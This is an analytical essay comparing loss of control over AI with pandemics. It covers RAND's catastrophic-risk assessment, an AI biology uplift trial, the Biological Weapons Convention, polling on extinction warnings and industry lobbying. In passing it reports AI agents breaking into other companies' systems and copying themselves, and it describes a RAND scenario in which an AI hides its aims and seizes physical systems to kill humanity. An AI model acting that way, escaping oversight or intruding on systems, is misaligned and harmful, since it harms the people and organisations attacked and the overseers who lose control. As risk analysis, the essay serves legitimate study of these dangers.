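A pandemic can start without anyone intending it. A virus can pass from an animal to a farmer, or leave a laboratory with an infected researcher, and cross several borders before any government notices. Loss of control over AI could also begin without an order or an enemy, so a pandemic seems a better comparison than nuclear war. But people know much more about pandemics than about AI.

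### What a pandemic has that loss of control lacks

Epidemiologists can use centuries of outbreaks to estimate roughly how often pandemics occur, but nobody can calculate comparable figures for loss of control of AI. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Anu Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) puts the death toll of the 1918 influenza at 50 to 100 million and counts nearly 7 million recorded deaths from COVID-19 by September 2023. By one estimate it cites, the chance of an influenza pandemic that kills at least 8 people in every 10,000 is about 1 percent in any year, and the chance of one as deadly as that of 1918 is below 0.02 percent.

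Epidemiologists also know how an outbreak grows. If each infected person infects two others on average, one case leads to about a thousand new ones in the tenth round of infection. If the average is below one, the outbreak dies out. Health officials can estimate this number early and lower it with vaccines or isolation while they are still learning about the virus. Loss of control has no such number. Even with viruses, though, knowing the mechanism doesn't make the outcome predictable. The viruses behind SARS, MERS and COVID-19 have very similar genomes, but the three outbreaks differed enormously in scale and severity.

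Finally, governments have agencies whose job is to deal with pandemics. Under the International Health Regulations, a government that identifies a possible international health emergency must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours. AI companies and governments have no comparable worldwide duty. A company that discovered one of its models copying itself onto other people's computers might have to tell a regulator in one country but not in another. Even with agencies in place, COVID-19 exposed serious weaknesses in both the American and the international response.

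### What the two may share

Computer failures can cross borders as easily as biological viruses do. The Federation of American Scientists report *Converging Risks* (2026) gives the example of NotPetya, a malicious program that spread automatically from network to network in 2017 and caused disruption far beyond its original target. An AI agent that could copy itself might spread in the same way, and might also change its methods when defenders blocked it. But the owner of an infected computer can disconnect it, wipe it and restore it from a backup, and a doctor cannot do that with a patient.

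Early action against either a pandemic or dangerous AI may look excessive. Suppose a city has 100 cases of a new disease and the number doubles every three days. A month later it will have about 100,000. Most parents would think it absurd to close the schools at 100 cases, but closing them at 100,000 would be late. A government that suspended an AI laboratory's work after an incident in which nobody was hurt would also be accused of overreacting. FAS borrows the term "evidence dilemma" from the 2026 International AI Safety Report for this problem. Governments that act early may commit themselves to weak or misdirected measures, while those that wait may face harm they can't reverse.

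When prevention works, hardly anyone sees the benefit. If few people fall ill in a pandemic, the low death toll looks like proof that the measures were unnecessary. Programmers spent years repairing software that could not handle the year 2000, and when little went wrong on New Year's Day, many people decided that the danger had been a hoax.

But sometimes there really was little to prevent. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and the vaccine probably caused a few hundred cases of a paralyzing nerve disorder, a clear example of response risk. Epidemiologists could at least establish afterwards that the virus had not spread. If governments halted a line of AI research and no catastrophe followed, it would be much harder to tell whether they had prevented one.

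### How RAND compared six hazards

In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of the gravest risks. They turned to a research center that RAND runs for the department. Willis and colleagues reviewed the literature on six hazards and described each under the same headings. Their findings on likelihood and evidence were roughly these:

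| Hazard | Likelihood | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain, and dependent on human decisions | Little empirical evidence and little rigorous modeling |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80 percent | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones |
| Severe pandemics | Human behavior raises it, while science may reduce the severity | Strong for natural outbreaks, very limited for laboratory accidents and engineered viruses |
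| Climate change | Less than 1 percent for warming above 4 °C | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades |
| Asteroids and comets | One globally devastating impact every 10 million years or so | A geological record and telescope observations |
| Supervolcanoes | One supereruption every 15,000 years or so | Clear evidence that they happen, less about their global effects |

The row on pandemics matters most for the comparison with AI. There is a long record of natural outbreaks but no comparable record of engineered pandemics, so anyone estimating the risk of an engineered one has to rely on theory, small experiments and guesses about what people will do. The 2023 statement on extinction refers to "pandemics" without distinguishing the two kinds, but AI resembles engineered pandemics much more than natural ones.

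Willis and colleagues did not rank the hazards by multiplying probability by harm, because they thought the evidence on several hazards was too thin and that a single number would hide how differently an eruption and a war come about. They classed AI under "deep uncertainty", in which analysts don't know, or can't agree on, which model describes the problem, what probabilities to put into it or how to value the outcomes. They traced how each hazard could lead to harm and asked where somebody might intervene, instead of forecasting. For AI, their options included continued human oversight of high-risk decisions, the ability to withdraw a faulty system, and a pause in development until safety protocols were in place.

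This seems a sensible way to handle ignorance, but they applied it inconsistently. They wrote that the uncertainties about AI are too large to judge with any confidence how the risk will change over ten years, but a table in the same chapter marks it as "increasing". They also found "no compelling evidence" that AI could disempower humanity within 30 years. That fairly describes what they had read by 2024, but a lack of evidence that something could happen is weak evidence that it couldn't, especially in a field they had just called deeply uncertain. The incidents of 2026 have since provided some evidence about how AI agents misbehave, though none about a takeover.

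Willis and colleagues listed ways to respond to and recover from a pandemic, such as developing treatments faster, but they called this whole category inapplicable to AI because nobody could specify how the catastrophe would unfold. This decision is harder to defend, because governments can prepare for a blackout or a food shortage without knowing its cause. That point is much of Kapoor and Narayanan's argument for resilience. Willis and colleagues come close to agreeing in their final chapter, where they recommend civil defense and stronger public institutions because these would help against many, possibly all, catastrophes.

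### A separate hazard or a cause of the others

Unlike an asteroid or a virus, AI has no physical effect of its own, so Willis and colleagues compare it to "pouring gas on a fire". AI could, for example, help someone design a pathogen or give a president a false warning of an attack. FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a framework for policymakers, also describes AI as worsening existing risks, including cyberattacks and the spread of biological weapons.

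In *Converging Risks*, FAS explains this with a formula common in American security agencies, in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. Suppose that AI makes the criminals who attack a hospital 50 percent more capable, makes its network 50 percent easier to enter and makes the damage 50 percent worse. None of these changes is dramatic, but together they more than triple the risk (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4). FAS warns against taking the formula literally, because the factors affect one another. When a hospital improves its defenses, for instance, the criminals change their methods.

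FAS, whose report the Future of Life Institute funded, also considers the possibility that increasingly autonomous systems become a threat themselves, rather than only modifying other risks. In that case, poor oversight could allow an AI system to become an attacker, as well as leave weaknesses for other attackers to exploit. FAS does not say how likely this is. It presents this view alongside the view of AI as a normal technology and looks for policies that would be useful under both.

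The Global Challenges Foundation takes a narrower approach and lists AI in military decision-making among its global catastrophic risks. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, focuses on decision support systems, which analyze intelligence and recommend actions to commanders. These systems can give unpredictable results in situations unlike those in their training data. A commander with little time may accept a recommendation without checking it, and the enemy, using similar software, may respond just as quickly. Garcia considers AI in nuclear command the most serious case.

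This seems to be another way AI could cause a war, but Garcia also argues that authority can pass from officers to machines "in ways that may not be intentionally chosen or fully understood". That would be a gradual loss of control inside an army. It would matter even if it never led to a nuclear war, because it might be unclear who was responsible when a machine's recommendation got civilians killed.

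In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes a RAND project in which he and two colleagues assumed that an AI system was trying to kill every human being, and asked whether it could succeed by using nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. They thought nuclear war would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. They considered a combination of pathogens a plausible route to extinction, though the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Extremely powerful greenhouse gases could also make the planet uninhabitable if someone produced enough of them in secret.

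To do any of this, the AI would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of key physical systems, get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after society collapsed. That would be a very severe loss of control. So even researchers who assume that AI can kill only through other hazards have to suppose that people have already lost control of it. The project provides little evidence about lesser catastrophes, because the team counted only complete extinction. It also could not have discovered a new route to disaster, because the team chose three familiar ones in advance.

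Whether AI counts as a separate hazard depends partly on what the list is for. If someone used AI to start an epidemic, a statistician counting deaths would record it under disease. An official trying to prevent the next one would want it listed under AI as well, if restricting a model could have stopped it. Loss of control could happen without any war or epidemic, and Chin lists it separately from AI-assisted weapons. A government that treated AI only as a cause of other hazards would divide the work between its health and defense ministries, and might make no one responsible for loss of control.

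### What the evidence from biology shows

Biology is a good test of the idea that AI makes other hazards worse, because researchers have run a large experiment on it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks without guidance. Together the tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, though they used a virus that is not known to cause disease. All the participants could use the internet, and about half, chosen at random, could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with the safety filters turned off.

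Access to AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The group with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (69 percent succeeded, against 55 percent) and generally got further through the steps of each task. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, which makes sense because keeping a dish of cells sterile is easier to learn by watching somebody than by reading instructions.

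The trial is less reassuring than the main result suggests. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues combined results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (meaning AI hindered them) to 2.62 times. The participants were given an equipped laboratory, which a real attacker might not have.

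Models have improved a great deal since then, and Anthropic has become less confident about their limits. The company uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached only the lower threshold, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. The company reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5 and, "with some uncertainty", about Mythos 5.1.

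These judgments don't contradict the trial, because a novice who can't recognize a wrong answer may gain little from a model that a trained biologist could use very effectively. The judgments are weaker evidence than the trial, however, because a company is assessing its own product. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes how much the assessment depends on tests that require a lot of human work. Such tests may be more realistic than automated ones, but outsiders cannot easily repeat them. Anthropic did act on its concern. It released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, and this must have shut out many legitimate researchers too.

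As Kapoor and Narayanan point out, advice is only part of what an attacker needs. Willis and colleagues divide making a biological weapon into five steps, from acquiring a pathogen to deploying it, and failure at any of them would probably stop the attacker. They also think a virus that keeps spreading from person to person would be considerably harder to engineer than one that sickens only people in the area where it is released. In their view, as knowledge and equipment become more widely available, the most important remaining barrier may be that few people want to carry out such an attack.

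The evidence so far is consistent with AI making an existing hazard moderately worse, perhaps more so when skilled people use it than when novices do. But this evidence concerns misuse, not loss of control. If an attack succeeded, doctors would fight the virus with the same vaccines and isolation wards they would use against a natural one, whereas there would be no equivalent defence against an AI system that nobody could correct.

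### The Biological Weapons Convention

Governments have already tried to ban biological weapons completely, and Sears counted the negotiations of 1968 to 1972 as a success. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, because a joint ban was making little progress. In November 1969 Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of American stocks without waiting for a Soviet promise. The Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling them, opened for signature in April 1972.

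Sears's three variables fit these events quite well. The United States and the Soviet Union had reached rough nuclear parity, and neither expected biological weapons to change their ranking. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who wanted a ban, had access to Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, while few generals were attached to a weapon that acted slowly and might infect their own troops. Nixon believed that nuclear weapons were enough to deter an attack. But a simpler explanation is that the United States gave up something it didn't much want. If so, the case offers little hope for restraining AI, which armies, companies and voters all want.

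The convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its secret program until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the program, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections neither side could prove that it was complying.

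Belfield doubted that the convention belonged among the successes because of the secret program, and the convention does seem to fail Sears's own test. It helped make biological weapons so disreputable that governments no longer admit to having them. But Anthropic cites a 2026 assessment by American intelligence agencies that several states probably still run offensive biological or chemical programs.

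The United States could tolerate an unverified treaty because it could still rely on its nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union cheated. A government that gave up advanced AI might have no such protection against a rival that secretly kept developing it. And if the danger is loss of control, that rival's carelessness could harm everyone who had kept the agreement.

Adding inspections later proved very difficult. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system for checking compliance, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose commercial and defense secrets. A vaccine laboratory can look much like a weapons laboratory. Similarly, a data center training a medical model looks from outside like one training something far more dangerous, and AI companies would certainly object to inspectors reading their code. But a large data center is much harder to hide than a vat of bacteria, so inspections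 might be easier for AI than for biology, at least while the most capable systems need enormous numbers of chips.

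## What warnings of catastrophe do to public opinion

Researchers have tested both the fears of critics and the hopes of campaigners about warnings of extinction, and so far the effects on the public look smaller than either side tends to assume. Critics fear that such warnings draw attention away from harm AI already does, such as biased hiring decisions, and some add that this suits the companies responsible. Campaigners hope that frightened citizens will press their governments to act.

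### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other worries

The complaint that warnings of catastrophe are a distraction became prominent in 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on risk assessment, quotes a *Nature* editorial from that year, which said "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and called for discussion of actual risks instead.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the complaint in three experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. All came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody took part twice.

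In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

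The extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If they had also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. They mostly didn't:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Effect of extinction headlines | Significant after correction? |
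|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability (1 to 5) | June | +0.12 | No |
| Capability (1 to 10) | June | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | June | +0.07 | No |
| Impact (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | Only just missed |
| Impact (1 to 10) | June | +0.11 | No |

The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. The drop of 0.42 in May is the only result that fits the complaint about distraction. Perhaps losing a job seems less serious to someone who has just read about the end of the world. But the larger June experiment did not reproduce the drop, and participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there was no consistent evidence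 of distraction. That is fair, though the title of their article is worded a little more firmly.

The experiments measured what people said soon after reading a few headlines. Years of alarming coverage might affect opinion differently, and by 2024 even the control group had lived through a year of it.

### From survey answers to agendas

A person can worry greatly about both extinction and the present harms of AI, but parliaments and newsrooms have limited time and space. A committee that spends an afternoon on extinction cannot spend it on hiring software. Legislators and editors might therefore neglect present harms even while voters go on worrying about them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, acknowledges that the experiments are evidence against individuals being distracted from present harms, but leaves open whether warnings of catastrophe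 divert funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords said that apocalyptic concerns were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The statement shows that members were worried about distraction, but it is not evidence that distraction had happened.

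To measure how the 2023 statement on extinction affected attention to AI's present harms, researchers would have to count hearings, bills and news stories about those harms before and after it, then estimate what the counts would have been without it. The estimate would be difficult because OpenAI had released ChatGPT six months earlier, which increased interest in almost every AI topic. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) raises the same problem with the claim that talk of extinction led to hype and investment. ChatGPT could have caused the investment, and the investment could then have made people more worried about extinction.

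Total attention to AI may also grow. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, for example, covered discrimination and workers' rights as well as the most powerful models, though one order is weak evidence.

### Whether extinction moves people to act

Some campaigners have come to doubt that warnings of extinction move many people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings about harms closer to people's everyday lives work much better. All four work in campaigning, communication or policy, at the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They believe the existential danger is real and wanted to know how to get the public to demand regulation. They have a professional interest in showing that the choice of message matters, although their result was unwelcome to many people who share their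 aims.

An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages at random, and respondents picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs had the highest average score, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last, though it did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth.

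This method forces people to choose between messages, so it ranks them without showing whether any would get someone to act. A message could come last and still persuade a lot of people. Each theme also had only three messages, so one very unpopular message could pull down its average, as one about an AI therapist did for mental health. Jobs was the winning theme, and people in focus groups cared deeply about it, but they rarely connected the risk to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

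Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They concede they have no direct evidence that these tendencies explain reactions to AI. They also point out that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero after the 2023 statement and rose only in August 2025, when the press was reporting on suicides linked to chatbots.

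They plan to begin with such harms and broaden the campaign from there. Anger about a chatbot could lead to laws on safety testing, independent audits and liability, which might also reduce the risk of a catastrophe. They admit that a campaign could just as easily end with only age limits for chatbots.

Other polls also suggest that people can believe in the danger without making it a priority. In The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. A larger share, 64 percent of Americans in YouGov's *AI* (2026), expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

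People may respond more when AI affects the place where they live. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that opposition to new data centers in people's own areas rose from 49 to 61 percent between early spring and early summer. Over the same months, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65 to 68 percent, a change that could be due to chance.

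### How many people think of AI unprompted

More Americans now name AI when asked what might cause human extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* describes surveys that asked Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. The question did not mention AI, but 7 percent of respondents listed it in December 2022. The figure rose to 12 percent in April 2023, 15 percent in April 2024, 24 percent in December 2025 and 34 percent around August 2026.

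Each survey had only about 300 respondents, again from Prolific. The latest rise of ten points probably isn't due to chance, but with samples that small the true rise could be from about 3 to 17 points. The Existential Risk Observatory, which wants awareness to increase, calls its own method rough and doesn't consider the 34 percent very meaningful by itself. Readers of an earlier Observatory post objected that someone may know about the danger from AI and still think three other dangers are more likely. Someone may also list AI while thinking extinction extremely unlikely.

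The timing suggests that events matter more than statements. The heavily publicized 2023 statement on extinction came during a year in which awareness rose by only 3 points, well within the margin of error. Awareness rose faster in the first months after the release of ChatGPT, by 5 points in four months, and in 2026, by 10 points in about eight months. The Observatory thinks faster progress in AI, the summer's incidents with uncontrolled agents, and the news coverage may have caused the 2026 rise. Five surveys are too few to separate these causes, especially since years of warnings may have changed how people interpreted the incidents.

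### AI beside nuclear war and pandemics

The 2023 statement put AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but the public has generally ranked it below both. When YouGov asked Americans in 2023 how concerned they were about nine possible causes of extinction, AI came fifth. About two-thirds were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons, and 53 percent about a pandemic. For *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), Rethink Priorities asked people in Britain to name the most likely causes without prompting, and 58 percent of respondents named climate change, 42 percent nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, 37 percent pandemics and 9 percent AI.

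The ranking had hardly changed by August 2025. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Americans could choose up to three likely causes from a list. Nuclear war was chosen by 55 percent, climate change by 34, a pandemic by 26, an asteroid by 22 and AI by 16. About 17 percent had chosen AI in 2023, so two years of warnings had made no visible difference on this measure. This result is hard to reconcile with the Observatory's rising figures, although much of the rise may have come after August 2025, and people on Prolific may follow AI more closely than most.

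Polls from the fall of 2026 produced much higher numbers, but they asked about AI on its own. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But people can be concerned about a threat without expecting it to happen, so these polls don't show that the public now sees AI as being as great a threat as nuclear war. Fear of extinction also doesn't seem to have made most people want drastic measures. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

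### An audience that came to listen

A longer argument can change minds, at least briefly. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event.

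The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. This overstates the change, because the average rose only from about 51 to 57 percent and most people did not change their answer. Newcomers' estimates changed most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

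The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and was already far more worried than most people. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. About half of the roughly 180 people present are missing from the comparison. Some of those included may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the two researchers. There was no control group. The second survey took place at the event, so it did not measure whether anyone still held the new opinion a month later or acted on it.

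### What security professionals expect

Governments listen to their own security officials as well as to voters. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 American national security practitioners and experts for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Of these, 87 percent were current or former US government employees. The median respondent saw a 33 percent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but answers varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 15 to 75 percent.

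They were much less worried about extinction. A majority put the chance that AI would cause it within 50 years below 1 percent, whereas more than a quarter of voters in The Argument's poll thought it likely. The professionals seem to think people could lose control of AI and survive. Still, 26 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Of the 56 who both estimated this risk and said how much of it they would accept, 61 percent put the risk at or above their limit.

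When asked to name the top three threats from AI to national security, 72 percent of the professionals included misuse by adversaries, while 39 percent included people gradually ceding agency to AI systems. Quinnipiac found a similar pattern among the public, with Americans much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity.

The survey did not use a representative sample of security officials. The institute sent 350 invitations through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, so people already interested in AI risk may have been more likely to respond. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, supported the project. However, the survey closed on July 15, six days before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so news of the attack cannot explain the high estimates of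 losing control.

### Party differences

Americans are so far less divided by party over extinction from AI than over extinction from climate change. In YouGov's 2025 poll, 56 percent of Democrats but only 12 percent of Republicans chose climate change as a likely cause of extinction. For AI, the figures were 12 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans. That small gap may be misleading, because respondents could choose only three causes and most Democrats used one of their choices on climate change. When YouGov asked whether people were concerned that some technology would end the human race, more Democrats than Republicans said they were, 46 percent to 37 percent.

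The parties differ more over what the government should do. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, up from 77 and 53 percent in the spring. The question covered AI in general, so the results don't show how many of these people were thinking of a catastrophe rather than jobs, privacy or their children.

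## Who gains from the warnings in American politics

In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies joined the public in calling for more regulation. Companies rarely ask for limits on their own products, so some critics suspect that executives warn of catastrophe to get the rules they want.

### The case against the companies

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decision-making, Kayser-Bril (2026) writes that cigarette makers showed other industries how to resist regulation. In December 1953, tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss evidence that smoking was harmful. They decided to call for more research instead of attacking the findings directly, and other industries later copied them. Experts for Meta and YouTube were still using this defense in March 2026,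 in a lawsuit over addictive design.

Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do the reverse by describing a future harm so large that present ones look minor, and then claiming that only the people who build these systems can control them. His main evidence is timing. In March 2023, Elon Musk and some other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed one. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act at the time, and politicians were discussing documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. By September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the words of the 2023 statement on extinction and praising American companies' voluntary rules. She later pushed to weaken the act.

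This account doesn't require a conspiracy, since Kayser-Bril thinks the executives probably just noticed which message worked and kept using it. But the order of events doesn't establish what persuaded von der Leyen. She may have listened to the scientists who signed the statement, or weakened the act for economic reasons. Kayser-Bril also notes that nuclear power companies always played down the danger of their reactors. The contrast makes the AI companies' behavior look odd, but it also suggests that frightening the public is a risky way to avoid regulation.

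### What each account predicts

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it oversees, or another special interest, instead of the public. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that AI is especially prone to it because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and those companies know far more than officials do. A legislator who wants to know what a new model can do may have to ask the company that made it. The problem can begin before anyone drafts a law. *Brainrot* (2026) notes that current priorities in AI safety rest partly on company-led initiatives.

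*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that regulatory capture need not be corrupt. Groups other than AI companies also have a motive for it. AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, doctors and teachers, who might want a regulator to protect them from it.

Sincere reformers and self-interested firms can back the same rule. The economist Bruce Yandle called this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", after the American laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers gained because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The bootleggers' support didn't make the Baptists insincere or show whether the laws were good. In AI, the same person can have both motives. An executive may sincerely fear losing control of a system and also own shares that would rise if Congress passed a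 particular bill.

A rule can favor large companies even if it treats everyone alike. Suppose safety audits cost any developer $50 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of its revenue on them, while a company with $1 billion would spend 5 percent. Capture can also produce weak rules. An industry may ask for a mild national law that overrides stricter state laws, an effect known as preemption. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts for a 2024 study of capture in AI policy, and the experts worried mainly about weak, missing or lopsided regulation.

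Companies that use fear to capture regulation can be expected to ask for rules that burden their rivals more than themselves, or for mild rules that displace stricter ones, while sincerely alarmed companies can be expected to ask for limits that restrict their own business. But a sincere company might also refuse to act alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem in its title. A laboratory that slows down by itself loses customers to a less careful rival, and the world is hardly safer. Both a frightened company and a calculating one would therefore prefer a rule that binds everybody. Better evidence of a company's motives is whom the rule would burden most, what the company does before anyone forces it to, and what its lobbyists put in writing.

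### The employees' letter and Amodei's call

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI laboratories signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The signers included senior executives, among them OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). These tools would be used to slow development if that became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

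The letter fits both accounts because its signatories asked for so little. A research program would cost the laboratories almost nothing, and OpenAI, in supporting the letter, said only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". But nothing in the letter's request would favor one company, and people from competing companies signed it. Lending their own engineers and computing power to the project would now be better evidence of the companies' sincerity than the signatures.

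Amodei (2026) went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. He proposed giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, setting common safety standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

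Anthropic adopted the first of these steps without waiting for anyone else. This had a real downside for the company, because evaluators working inside it can find and report embarrassing things. But it kept some control, and redacted parts of METR's October assessment.

Anthropic gives up less under the other steps. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. If every company slows down equally, the leader stays ahead. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he objects to letting the industry police itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

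David Sacks, who had been President Trump's AI czar and still advised him, said that worried companies should slow down and stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He wanted product liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes, instead of government approvals. He called the fears "a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

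Sacks's challenge has some force. OpenAI paused its own model training after the July incident, so a company can evidently stop for a while without a law requiring it. A longer pause would be harder because competitors would keep going. Liability is also a poor remedy for a catastrophe that leaves no company able to pay for the damage or no court to order payment.

### The lawsuit over slowing down

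On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an unlawful agreement among competitors by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to let companies talk about safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Felstead had warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), that antitrust law might prevent even a well-meant pause.

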